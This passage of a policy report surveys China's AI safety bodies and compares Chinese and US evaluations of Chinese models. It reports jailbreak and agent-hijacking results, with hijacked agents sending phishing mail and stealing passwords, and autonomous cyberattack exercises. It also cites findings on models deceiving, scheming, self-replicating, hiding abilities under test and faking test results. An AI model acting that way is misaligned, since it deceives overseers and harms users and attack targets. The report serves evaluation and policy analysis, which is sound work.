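CnAISDA also arrived too late for its original purpose. Ten members attended the November 2024 meeting in San Francisco without China, although some Chinese experts joined parts of it. By the time CnAISDA appeared at the Paris summit, the new American administration had lost interest in AI safety, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

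### What CnAISDA has produced

CnAISDA's first product was a six-point initiative that it distributed in Paris. The initiative proposed that safety institutes share good practice alongside the United Nations, and that scientists and governments agree on "red lines". In English, it also called on them to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, it called for early warning of such systems but did not mention thresholds. The English version is slightly firmer because setting a threshold requires someone to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

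In July 2025 CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first plenary there to focus on safety. At the session, CAICT and its industry alliance released a revised version of their voluntary safety commitments for companies. The main changes were a broader promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", which the text did not define, and a new promise to take part in international dialogue. The commitments and the website that tracks them belong to CAICT and the alliance, so CnAISDA mainly hosted the release.

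The latest event on record, a closed-door evening meeting that CnAISDA held at the same conference on 18 July 2026, was smaller and more technical. It covered testing and standards for advanced AI. More than 70 people came, including members of British, American, Dutch, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named the main risks as misuse, loss of control over AI working on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He presented a Tsinghua team's work on automated safety testing, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scheme for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

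Again, CnAISDA's members did the technical work, and none of the published accounts credits CnAISDA itself with a model test or a standard. The July agenda included the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, so 17 months after the launch, participants apparently still had questions about the purpose of such bodies. But few other Chinese organisations could bring together that mix of foreign delegates and Chinese testers, and such a meeting is useful to governments that want to compare methods.

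### The laboratories behind the name

Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for evaluating advanced models. It trains its own large models, so its engineers know how to examine saved copies from different stages of training and records of a model's internal activity, which reveal much more than typing questions into a chatbot. The laboratory also runs a safety research programme and OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. At the 2025 plenary, Huo praised the laboratory's "45-degree law", Zhou's principle that safety should improve in proportion to ability.

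The same strengths create a conflict of interest, because the laboratory develops models, receives state support and does commercial work, and may also have to judge its competitors' products. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

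BAAI also builds models and runs a testing platform, but Elmgren and Guest thought its work bringing people together mattered more. It has been closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At its June 2024 conference, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national safety institute. Singer and colleagues treat this as the first public sign that China might create one. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

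The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, is easy to confuse with CnAISDA. It dates from September 2024 and serves the Beijing city government, and Zeng is its director. Its researchers have produced ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests covering subjects such as the autonomy of AI agents and catastrophic risks. The institute is not a founding member of CnAISDA, although Zeng appears on CnAISDA's website and the Academy institute where he is a professor is a member. A similar Shanghai city body, launched in July 2024, is not a founding member either. Nobody has publicly explained the omissions. The city bodies may have lost the contest to become the national institute.

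CAICT has the closest working relationship with companies. In 2026 it invited them to register for a new round of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Shanghai and Beijing specialise to some extent in different parts of AI safety testing, but their roles overlap. Triolo sees Shanghai as building the infrastructure for testing models and Beijing as defining which risks to test for and why. However, the Shanghai laboratory published its own framework of risks and red lines with Concordia AI in 2025, and BAAI and CAICT both run testing platforms from Beijing. As Triolo says, nobody has yet combined the two cities' strengths into a trusted national system for independent testing.

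### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put far more diplomatic effort into a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi Jinping and a vice foreign minister repeated the proposal in international meetings later that year. *AI Safety in China* still found the details sparse at that point. Twenty-nine countries signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

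The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Lingua Sinica reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and that no major Western economy joined. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, although the organisation is outside the UN system. The next day Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

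Unlike CnAISDA, the new organisation has a founding treaty and its own headquarters. But none of the three aims China announced for it in 2025 requires testing AI models: deepening cooperation on innovation, narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI, and coordinating governance.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the Shanghai conference, describes two interpretations of the organisation. One is that China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on China before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. The other is that the organisation could complement UN plans, because both offer poorer countries training, computing power and data. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about the organisation's actual programme. The organisation is not a safety institute under either interpretation.

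The organisation is now more politically important than CnAISDA but has not taken over its role. Two days after the signing, CnAISDA hosted delegates from Britain and the United States, neither of which had joined the new organisation. A Western government that wants to discuss how to test a model would still do better to approach CnAISDA or one of its members.

### CnAISDA beside its foreign counterparts

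CnAISDA calls itself China's counterpart to bodies such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The table compares what outsiders can establish about each.

| | CnAISDA | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None known; not formally part of the government | Government body; can recommend but not license or block a model | Government body, but not a regulator |
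| Staff and budget | None of its own in October 2025; unknown since | Current size unknown | More than 100 staff and £50 million a year, as reported in mid-2025; current figures unknown |
| Access to unreleased models | None known | Voluntary, through agreements with five American developers | Works with developers; current terms unknown |
| Published tests | None known in its own name; members publish theirs | Yes, but officials reportedly ordered a pause in June 2026 | Yes |

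The three institutions differ least in legal authority, because none can stop a company from releasing a model. They differ more in staff and access. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic, and CAISI's agreements with developers remain voluntary.

Other parts of each government complicate the comparison. In China, the CAC can keep a public chatbot off the market, but its tests have mostly been about content. Asia Society analysts conclude that Beijing still lacks "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

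Some testing is also secret. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear and radiological weapons. Chinese security agencies may run similar tests, and outsiders would not necessarily know. The blanks in CnAISDA's column therefore show that it is a weak institution, but they don't rule out testing for dangerous abilities elsewhere in the Chinese government.

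### Diplomatic front or route to the leadership

Sceptics have a strong case that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and Singer and colleagues share that view. By Sheehan's account, the government wanted a seat at an international meeting and approved a body that had an English-only website and no staff and was launched abroad. Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators told him in July 2026 that "safety" still meant security and control of information in practice. He found that company laboratories treated safety as compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

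The case that the scientists are insincere is much weaker. Yao told an audience in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He was raising such fears before CnAISDA existed, both in China and abroad.

More hopeful observers think people like Yao now have a route to the leadership. Singer and colleagues suggested that Xi's call for early warning and emergency response, in his April 2025 speech to the Politburo, might reflect CnAISDA's influence. MIRI's memo on promising signals from China cites CnAISDA's description of itself, which is weak evidence, and the speech could have had other sources. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo at that session, is not among the leading CnAISDA figures named by Elmgren, Singer and Guest. Three months later, he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control.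 At least one route to the Politburo for such concerns therefore seems to have bypassed CnAISDA.

The two views can be reconciled. The government wanted representation abroad and the scientists wanted a platform, so each had something to offer the other. Sheehan could not tell whether CnAISDA gives its members any influence they lacked before, and there is little sign so far that it does. Zhou and Wei probably affect Chinese rules more through their posts at TC260, where they help draft standards, than through their work for CnAISDA.

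Better records could answer part of the question. A budget line for CnAISDA in the accounts of Tsinghua or the NDRC would show that someone had decided to fund it. Job advertisements would show how it planned to use the money, for example whether it was recruiting biologists and cybersecurity testers or event organisers. Procurement notices might reveal purchases of computing power or a secure test facility. An agreement that let CnAISDA or one of its members examine a DeepSeek or Alibaba model before release would be far more informative, especially if a bad result then delayed the launch.

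Missing records would be weaker evidence, because member institutions could pay for staff from their own budgets, companies could keep access agreements confidential, and some Chinese government websites do not load from abroad. Influence over leaders is even harder to document, because scientists can brief officials in private. The public signs to look for are the names of people who lecture the Politburo or draft binding rules. If one of CnAISDA's leading figures gave the next Politburo lecture on AI, that would be better evidence of access to the leadership than another session at the Shanghai conference.

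## Tests of Chinese models by Chinese and US bodies

CnAISDA has published no model tests in its own name, but other organisations in Beijing and Shanghai have, and CAISI in Washington has tested models from some of the same companies. Each published test is evidence about both the models and the testers. For example, a test can show that a chatbot writes attack code, and also whether the testers named the chatbot and checked that its code worked.

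### CAICT's certificates and coding tests

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, and companies take part voluntarily. According to ChinAI, CAICT planned to test their products for the 2026 round in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish results. The round has five categories, and each category's heading contains the word *anquan*.

| Category | Example of a test |
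|---|---|
| Internal safety/security | Coding models |
| Platform safety/security | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| Application safety/security | AI on smartphones |
| AI-empowered safety/security | Automated tests involving agents |
| Infrastructure safety/security | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

The last test's English name is ambiguous. An "autonomy rate" could measure how much code AI writes without human help, which would be relevant to loss of control. But in Chinese technology policy, "autonomous" often means home-grown, so the test might instead measure how far a company's software depends on foreign suppliers. The second meaning is more likely because the test is listed under infrastructure.

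A certificate helps a company sell its product, so companies will mostly enter products they expect to pass. That makes the poor results of CAICT's coding tests in July 2025 more striking. CAICT examined 15 open-weight coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

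Concordia AI's summary gives the main numbers. When testers without expertise asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of more advanced prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. CAICT also had models explain code. The models made mistakes, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse to be lower.

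CAICT works for the ministry that promotes the industry, so it had little reason to exaggerate the faults of China's best-known models. It also showed some skill in the tests, because reporting that code works, or that it needs no changes, takes more than checking a chatbot's answers for forbidden content, which is most of what the filing test requires. But CAICT anonymised most of the results. A bank choosing a coding model could learn that two of the 15 were high-risk but not which two, and the developers of those two faced little public pressure to fix them.

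Some of CAICT's other numbers are hard to interpret. It reported a "200% surge" in harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 when testers tried to induce such output. Without the starting rate, that could mean a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 20 percent to 60 percent. Even so, Ding, who has compared several Chinese evaluations, thought CAICT's clearly stood out for its regular updates.

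### Warning lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory covers dangers that hardly appear in CAICT's published results. Its risk framework, written with Concordia AI, sorts models into three zones for each danger. A developer may release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model that crosses the "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment.

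In July 2025 the laboratory published a technical report assessing recent leading models against these lines in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory found that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

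The laboratory then helped build a harder cyber test, PACEbench, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its designers thought existing tests were too easy and artificial. In PACEbench, a model faces several computers at once without knowing which are vulnerable, and it has to chain attacks and get past real defensive software. Of the seven leading models tested, some exploited a single simple flaw, but performance dropped sharply on larger networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. Concordia AI reported the results in late 2025, along with the designers' conclusion that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

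Later British and American tests showed that this reassurance was soon out of date. The work still shows that the laboratory can build a realistic attack environment and name the behaviours, such as scheming and self-replication, that would make an AI system hard to control. But the framework is voluntary, so other companies can ignore its red lines.

### Concordia's risk index

Concordia AI runs the broadest public comparison. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* announced a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers four risks: cyberattack, biological misuse, chemical misuse and loss of control. Concordia calls it China's first platform of this kind to focus on catastrophic risks.

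The platform's risk index combines a score for what a model can do with a score for how well its safeguards work. The simplest way to build such an index is to multiply ability by the share of protection that is missing. Here is how that would work with invented numbers, on scales from 0 to 100:

- A model with an ability of 60 and safeguards of 70 has an index of 60 × 0.30 = 18.
- A stronger model with an ability of 80 and the same safeguards has an index of 80 × 0.30 = 24.
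- A weaker model with an ability of 40 and safeguards of only 10 has an index of 40 × 0.90 = 36.

The weakest model gets the worst score because it refuses so little. This kind of index is useful to a regulator, who cares about what users can get from a model. But the index can rise because models have become more capable or because their safeguards have become worse, and the score alone may not show which.

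In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The simple formula above could not easily produce such a jump from ability alone. Even if the first model improved from 60 to a perfect 100, its index would only rise from 18 to 30. But if the formula counts only ability above a threshold of 50, because a model below that level gives an attacker little real help, the first model's index is (60 − 50) × 0.30 = 3 and the second's is (80 − 50) × 0.30 = 9. The same 20-point gain in ability then triples the index with no change in safeguards.

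Part of the rise may have come from a change in method, since Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. But outside evidence points to a real jump in ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that in April two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability since it began testing.

Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The result is awkward for developers everywhere, including the Chinese companies that Concordia advises. Concordia's platform is not fully independent of the Shanghai laboratory's work, because Concordia helped write the laboratory's framework. If both rank dangers in the same way, it may be because the same people chose the categories.

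### What CAISI has measured

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to study leading ones and publish evaluations of them. Its tasks include assessing the abilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and possible security flaws and "malign foreign influence", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

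| Published | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
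| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (cyber only, with UK AISI) | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (cyber) | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

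By 2026 CAISI was expressing the gap in months. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving, V4 Pro should succeed about 7 percent of the time. CAISI found that the first American model to reach a similar level was GPT-5, released about eight months before V4 Pro.

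A single estimate of a model's lag can hide large differences between fields. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics, close to GPT-5.5's 100 percent. On a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks in one benchmark.

The estimated lag fell from eight months to six between May and July 2026, but the evaluations covered different companies' models, and CAISI left the abstract reasoning test, on which V4 Pro had done badly, out of the calculation for GLM-5.2. The drop therefore doesn't show that China caught up by two months.

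CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it either, a large improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. But GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in software) with tools and many steps.

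The two results are compatible. GLM-5.2 had learned to recognise requests that sound criminal, but an exploit-building task looks much like ordinary security research. A tester who only asked questions in a chat window would have thought the safeguards quite good, and China's filing test has the same weakness.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and in how much detail, not whether its answers were accurate. The result therefore shows a gap in the safeguards but not how much the answers would help an attacker.

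### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The UK AISI and the US CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights.

The main exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path that its designers had deliberately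 left open.

In a separate test of exploit-building, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that on 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic and also tested the model themselves. They found that, like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits autonomously, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques did not succeed against Anthropic's protected models.

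Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells closed models, so it benefits if governments and customers distrust open-weight ones. Its finding on ability has some outside support. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. That result is closer to the concerns about loss of control in version 3.0 of the Framework than anything prominent in CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models.

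### Are CAISI's comparisons fair?

The political presentation of the first evaluation gave reason for suspicion. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI reports to Lutnick's department, and its instructions describe the systems it tests as belonging to an adversary.

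But CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

The choice of benchmarks can also tilt a comparison. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. It also used two tests whose questions were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

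One of the private tests, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74 percent on a well-known public test of software engineering and 44 percent on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 81 and 78. V4 Pro's drop is weak evidence of a fault specific to DeepSeek's model, such as training aimed at the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, scored 73 and 41. PortBench may be much harder for models at that level.

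CAISI's test of GLM-5.2's safeguards is more open to objection, because it compared the bare model with American models that still had their companies' additional filters. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which might also have filters. It explains that it wanted to reproduce what a customer gets by downloading the model. That approach is sensible for an American company thinking of running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it is less fair as a judgment of how much care Z.ai takes with its public chatbot.

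For tests of ability, by contrast, CAISI switched off the American models' filters to measure the most they could do. The scores compare the two countries' technology well, but they overstate the advantage an ordinary user gets from an American model, because the filters may block that user's dangerous requests. Someone planning a cyberattack might get more practical help from a weaker Chinese model that does not refuse.

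Small differences between scores also deserve caution. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on the exploit-building benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint page on Kimi K3 gave the same model 24 percent on the same benchmark and did not explain the change. A difference of that size hardly matters in a comparison with the best American model, which scores 57 percent, but it would matter when ranking two Chinese models three points apart.

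CAISI's assessments have also drawn complaints for being slow. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, 22 days later. The document includes a stock market value from 17 July, so the public version appeared at least a month after the model's release, and anyone could download the model throughout that time.

In June 2026, Hsiao relayed another outlet's claim that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). CAISI still published three assessments of Chinese models between July and September. The order may have applied only to American models, officials may have dropped it, or the claim may have been wrong.

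### The CNAS assessment

The best-known American attempt to pull these results together is *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler combined public benchmarks, developers' documents, threat reports and accounts of how people had used the models, but ran no new tests. He sorted the risks into three domains: physical force (including cyberattack), the control of information, and economic power. For each, he asked what the Chinese state might do with AI directly and what might follow from the worldwide spread of Chinese models.

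Remler mainly argues that Washington should focus on what a Chinese model can do rather than how many months it is behind. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American one would do it better. This is a strong objection to CAISI's preferred measure. The Kimi K3 test partly answers it, since completing a 32-step attack shows what a model can do regardless of how it compares with others.

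His forecast about cyberattacks has held up well. He judged that Chinese models could help with separate stages of an attack but needed human guidance for complex ones, and that they might stop needing it during 2026. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack within two months.

The report is less consistent on biology. Remler cites a virology test on which DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6 percent, against a human average of 22.6 percent. He also says safeguards collapsed as companies moved to reasoning models. On one set of harmful biological questions, the refusal rate fell from 98 percent to 6 percent for Tencent's models and from 96 percent to 7 percent for ByteDance's. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the problem, and he infers that companies were patching their models to improve their published scores. He may be right, but the same pattern would appear if companies fixed a fault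 after learning about it. Remler then concludes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, although he has just reported that some of their newer models refuse harmful biological questions at high rates.

His claim that Chinese models grow more loyal to the Party with every generation also goes beyond the evidence. CAISI asked models about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counted how many official talking points they repeated. In Chinese, DeepSeek R1 scored 9.3 percent and its May 2025 update scored 25.7 percent, which fits the claim. But Moonshot's later Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as the update, and a later Alibaba model scored only about 14 percent. In its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, CAISI warned readers not to compare the scores directly with those in its DeepSeek report, because it had expanded the set of questions.

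Remler criticised the Commerce Department for publishing only three assessments of Chinese models, all late, and proposed a deadline of 72 hours after a model's release. CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 took seven days and covered only cyber risks, using a selective set of tests. A 72-hour deadline would therefore probably produce a shallow first report, with the harder work done later.

In China, the business site Huxiu carried a translation of the report in September 2026, with an introduction that called the report a product of confrontational thinking and said it did not represent objective fact.

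### Where Chinese and American results can be compared

CAICT, an institute under a Chinese ministry, and CAISI, an office of the US Commerce Department, both tested DeepSeek models in 2025. Apparently without coordinating, both found weak protection against cyber misuse. Their numbers are not directly comparable, because CAICT used its own prompts, mixed DeepSeek's models with Alibaba's and Zhipu's, and did not say which result belonged to which model. An American official could raise the weak protection with Chinese counterparts by citing CAICT alone.

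Chinese and US tests of political content may favor opposite answers. In a joint test of DeepSeek R1 with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. CAISI counted how often the same model repeated official Chinese positions. If CAICT's categories were partly political, as Chinese content rules would suggest, a change that improved R1's result in one test could worsen it in the other, although both bodies would call the result a security matter.

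The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 cyberattack test and the 2026 joint test of Kimi K3 used different conditions, so the laboratory's seemingly more cautious finding is not directly comparable with the joint result. PACEbench, the laboratory's test, included working defences, and no model got past them. "The Last Ones", used in the joint test, had no defences, and Kimi K3 got through it in one of ten attempts. Separating the effect of improved models from that of the missing defences would require running Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 on PACEbench.

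The British and American governments' results agree most closely. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on its narrow cyber tasks, as CAISI had. The two institutes work together closely, so this is a weaker check than a matching result from CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory would be. Concordia's cyber scores could be a more independent check, and Remler put some of them on the same chart as CAISI's. But he noted that a model scores higher on identical tasks when the tester gives it better supporting software, so part of any difference reflects the tester's methods.

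The two sides' tests differ most on loss of control. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia have both published results on it, while CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have concentrated on ability, hijacking, misuse and censorship. An American negotiator who wanted to know whether a Chinese model would deceive its operators would therefore learn more from these Chinese sources than from CAISI. CAICT observed in 2025 that foreign tests tended to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones emphasised compliance with domestic law and values, which is true of the filing test but not of the Chinese work on loss of control.

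### What the published tests miss

All of these bodies mainly test models that the public can already use. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers. It has no known agreement that gives it access to Chinese models before release, and Chinese testers have no known right to demand such access. These published results therefore would not reveal a more dangerous system that Alibaba or DeepSeek kept for internal use.

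Even for public models, the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum. CAISI limited how much computing each model could use on a task, and a patient attacker could use more. It also left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on the ease of misuse. A model may also hide its abilities if it detects that it is being tested, a danger that TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 of the Framework.

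Many of the benchmarks are public, so their questions may be in the models' training data. Private benchmarks avoid this problem, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions or repeat the tests. Researchers also cannot check CAICT's anonymous results, because they do not know which model received which rating.

Secret testing is the hardest omission to assess. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) drew on NIST's finding about GLM-5.3 in its November 2026 joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Homeland Security Committee also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so some American officials have seen evidence that the public has not. Remler wanted the Energy Department to set up a classified programme to attack Chinese models. Chinese security agencies may also have secret results, so CAICT's coding tests show only what one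 civilian institute was able and willing to publish in 2025.

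## What companies and regulators do

A test can show what a model is able to do, but not whether a company would hold back a profitable model because of a bad result, or whether a regulator would make it do so. The conduct of companies and regulators is better evidence of both, especially when they give up money, time or freedom of action.

### The AI Safety Commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages, on 24 December 2024. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. Concordia AI lists six promises: to set up dedicated safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data, secure software and hardware, allow outside oversight, and do research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

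Signing placed almost no burden on the companies, because nobody can enforce the promises. CAICT later asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in safety tests, and it referred them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted to collect good practice rather than to find violations. It is unclear how many companies replied, and no independent check of their conduct appears to have followed. According to AI Safety in China, 13 companies signed a second set of commitments, on agents, in early February 2026.

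Three Chinese companies have also signed the international commitments from the May 2024 Seoul AI summit, which put more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. Committing to a threshold is harder than committing to a safety team, which can exist for years without stopping anything. If a company releases a model that crosses its threshold, outsiders can ask why.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of yellow and red lines is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the OpenAI and Anthropic policies, but the laboratory is state-backed and no company has to follow the framework. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or ByteDance had published its own policy by late 2026, or whether any of them routinely publishes tests for dangerous abilities before a release. Much of the public evidence about their models comes from outsiders, as with the British and American test of Kimi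 K3.

### Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance

Three companies took more concrete steps in the autumn of 2026. AI Safety in China reported on 10 September that Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, on 15 October that ByteDance had a new safety department, and on 29 October that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks.

The staged release is the most interesting of the three, because a model can lose its market lead within weeks if its developer delays. The delay was short, and the weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A few weeks can still be useful if the developer spends them testing the model, strengthening its refusals or giving software companies time to fix the flaws the model can find. It is unclear which of these Zhipu did, and Anthropic's researchers found the model's safeguards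 easy to get past.

Companies also have a commercial reason to release a model in stages. A company that sells access before giving away the weights is the model's only seller in the meantime. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3 in July and is not known to have presented it as a safety measure. Zhipu's decision would be much better evidence of caution if the company had said in advance which test result would make it withhold the weights.

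Moonshot's limits on cyberattacks have a different weakness. The company can refuse or suspend users of its own service, but not people running downloaded copies of K3. The government may also have influenced the limits, since news of them came 13 days after Beijing proposed to ban exports of AI-driven malware technology. Either way, they probably cost Moonshot some business, because legitimate security researchers ask for the same kinds of help as attackers.

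ByteDance pays salaries to staff its department, but the department's value depends on whether it can stop a launch. ByteDance is at least better able than Moonshot to deal with problems found after launch, because it releases the weights of only some of its models, and a developer can still repair or withdraw a closed model.

Some safety work needs no such explanation because it also makes a company's products better. The October newsletter that reported ByteDance's department also covered how DeepSeek deals with reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing the task. For example, a coding agent that fakes its test results is a safety problem and is also less useful to customers.

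### The case for giving models away

Despite these steps, Chinese developers kept releasing powerful open-weight models in 2026, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, with little public documentation of what they had tested for. Caution would matter most in the decision to release weights, because a developer cannot recall them if it later discovers a danger.

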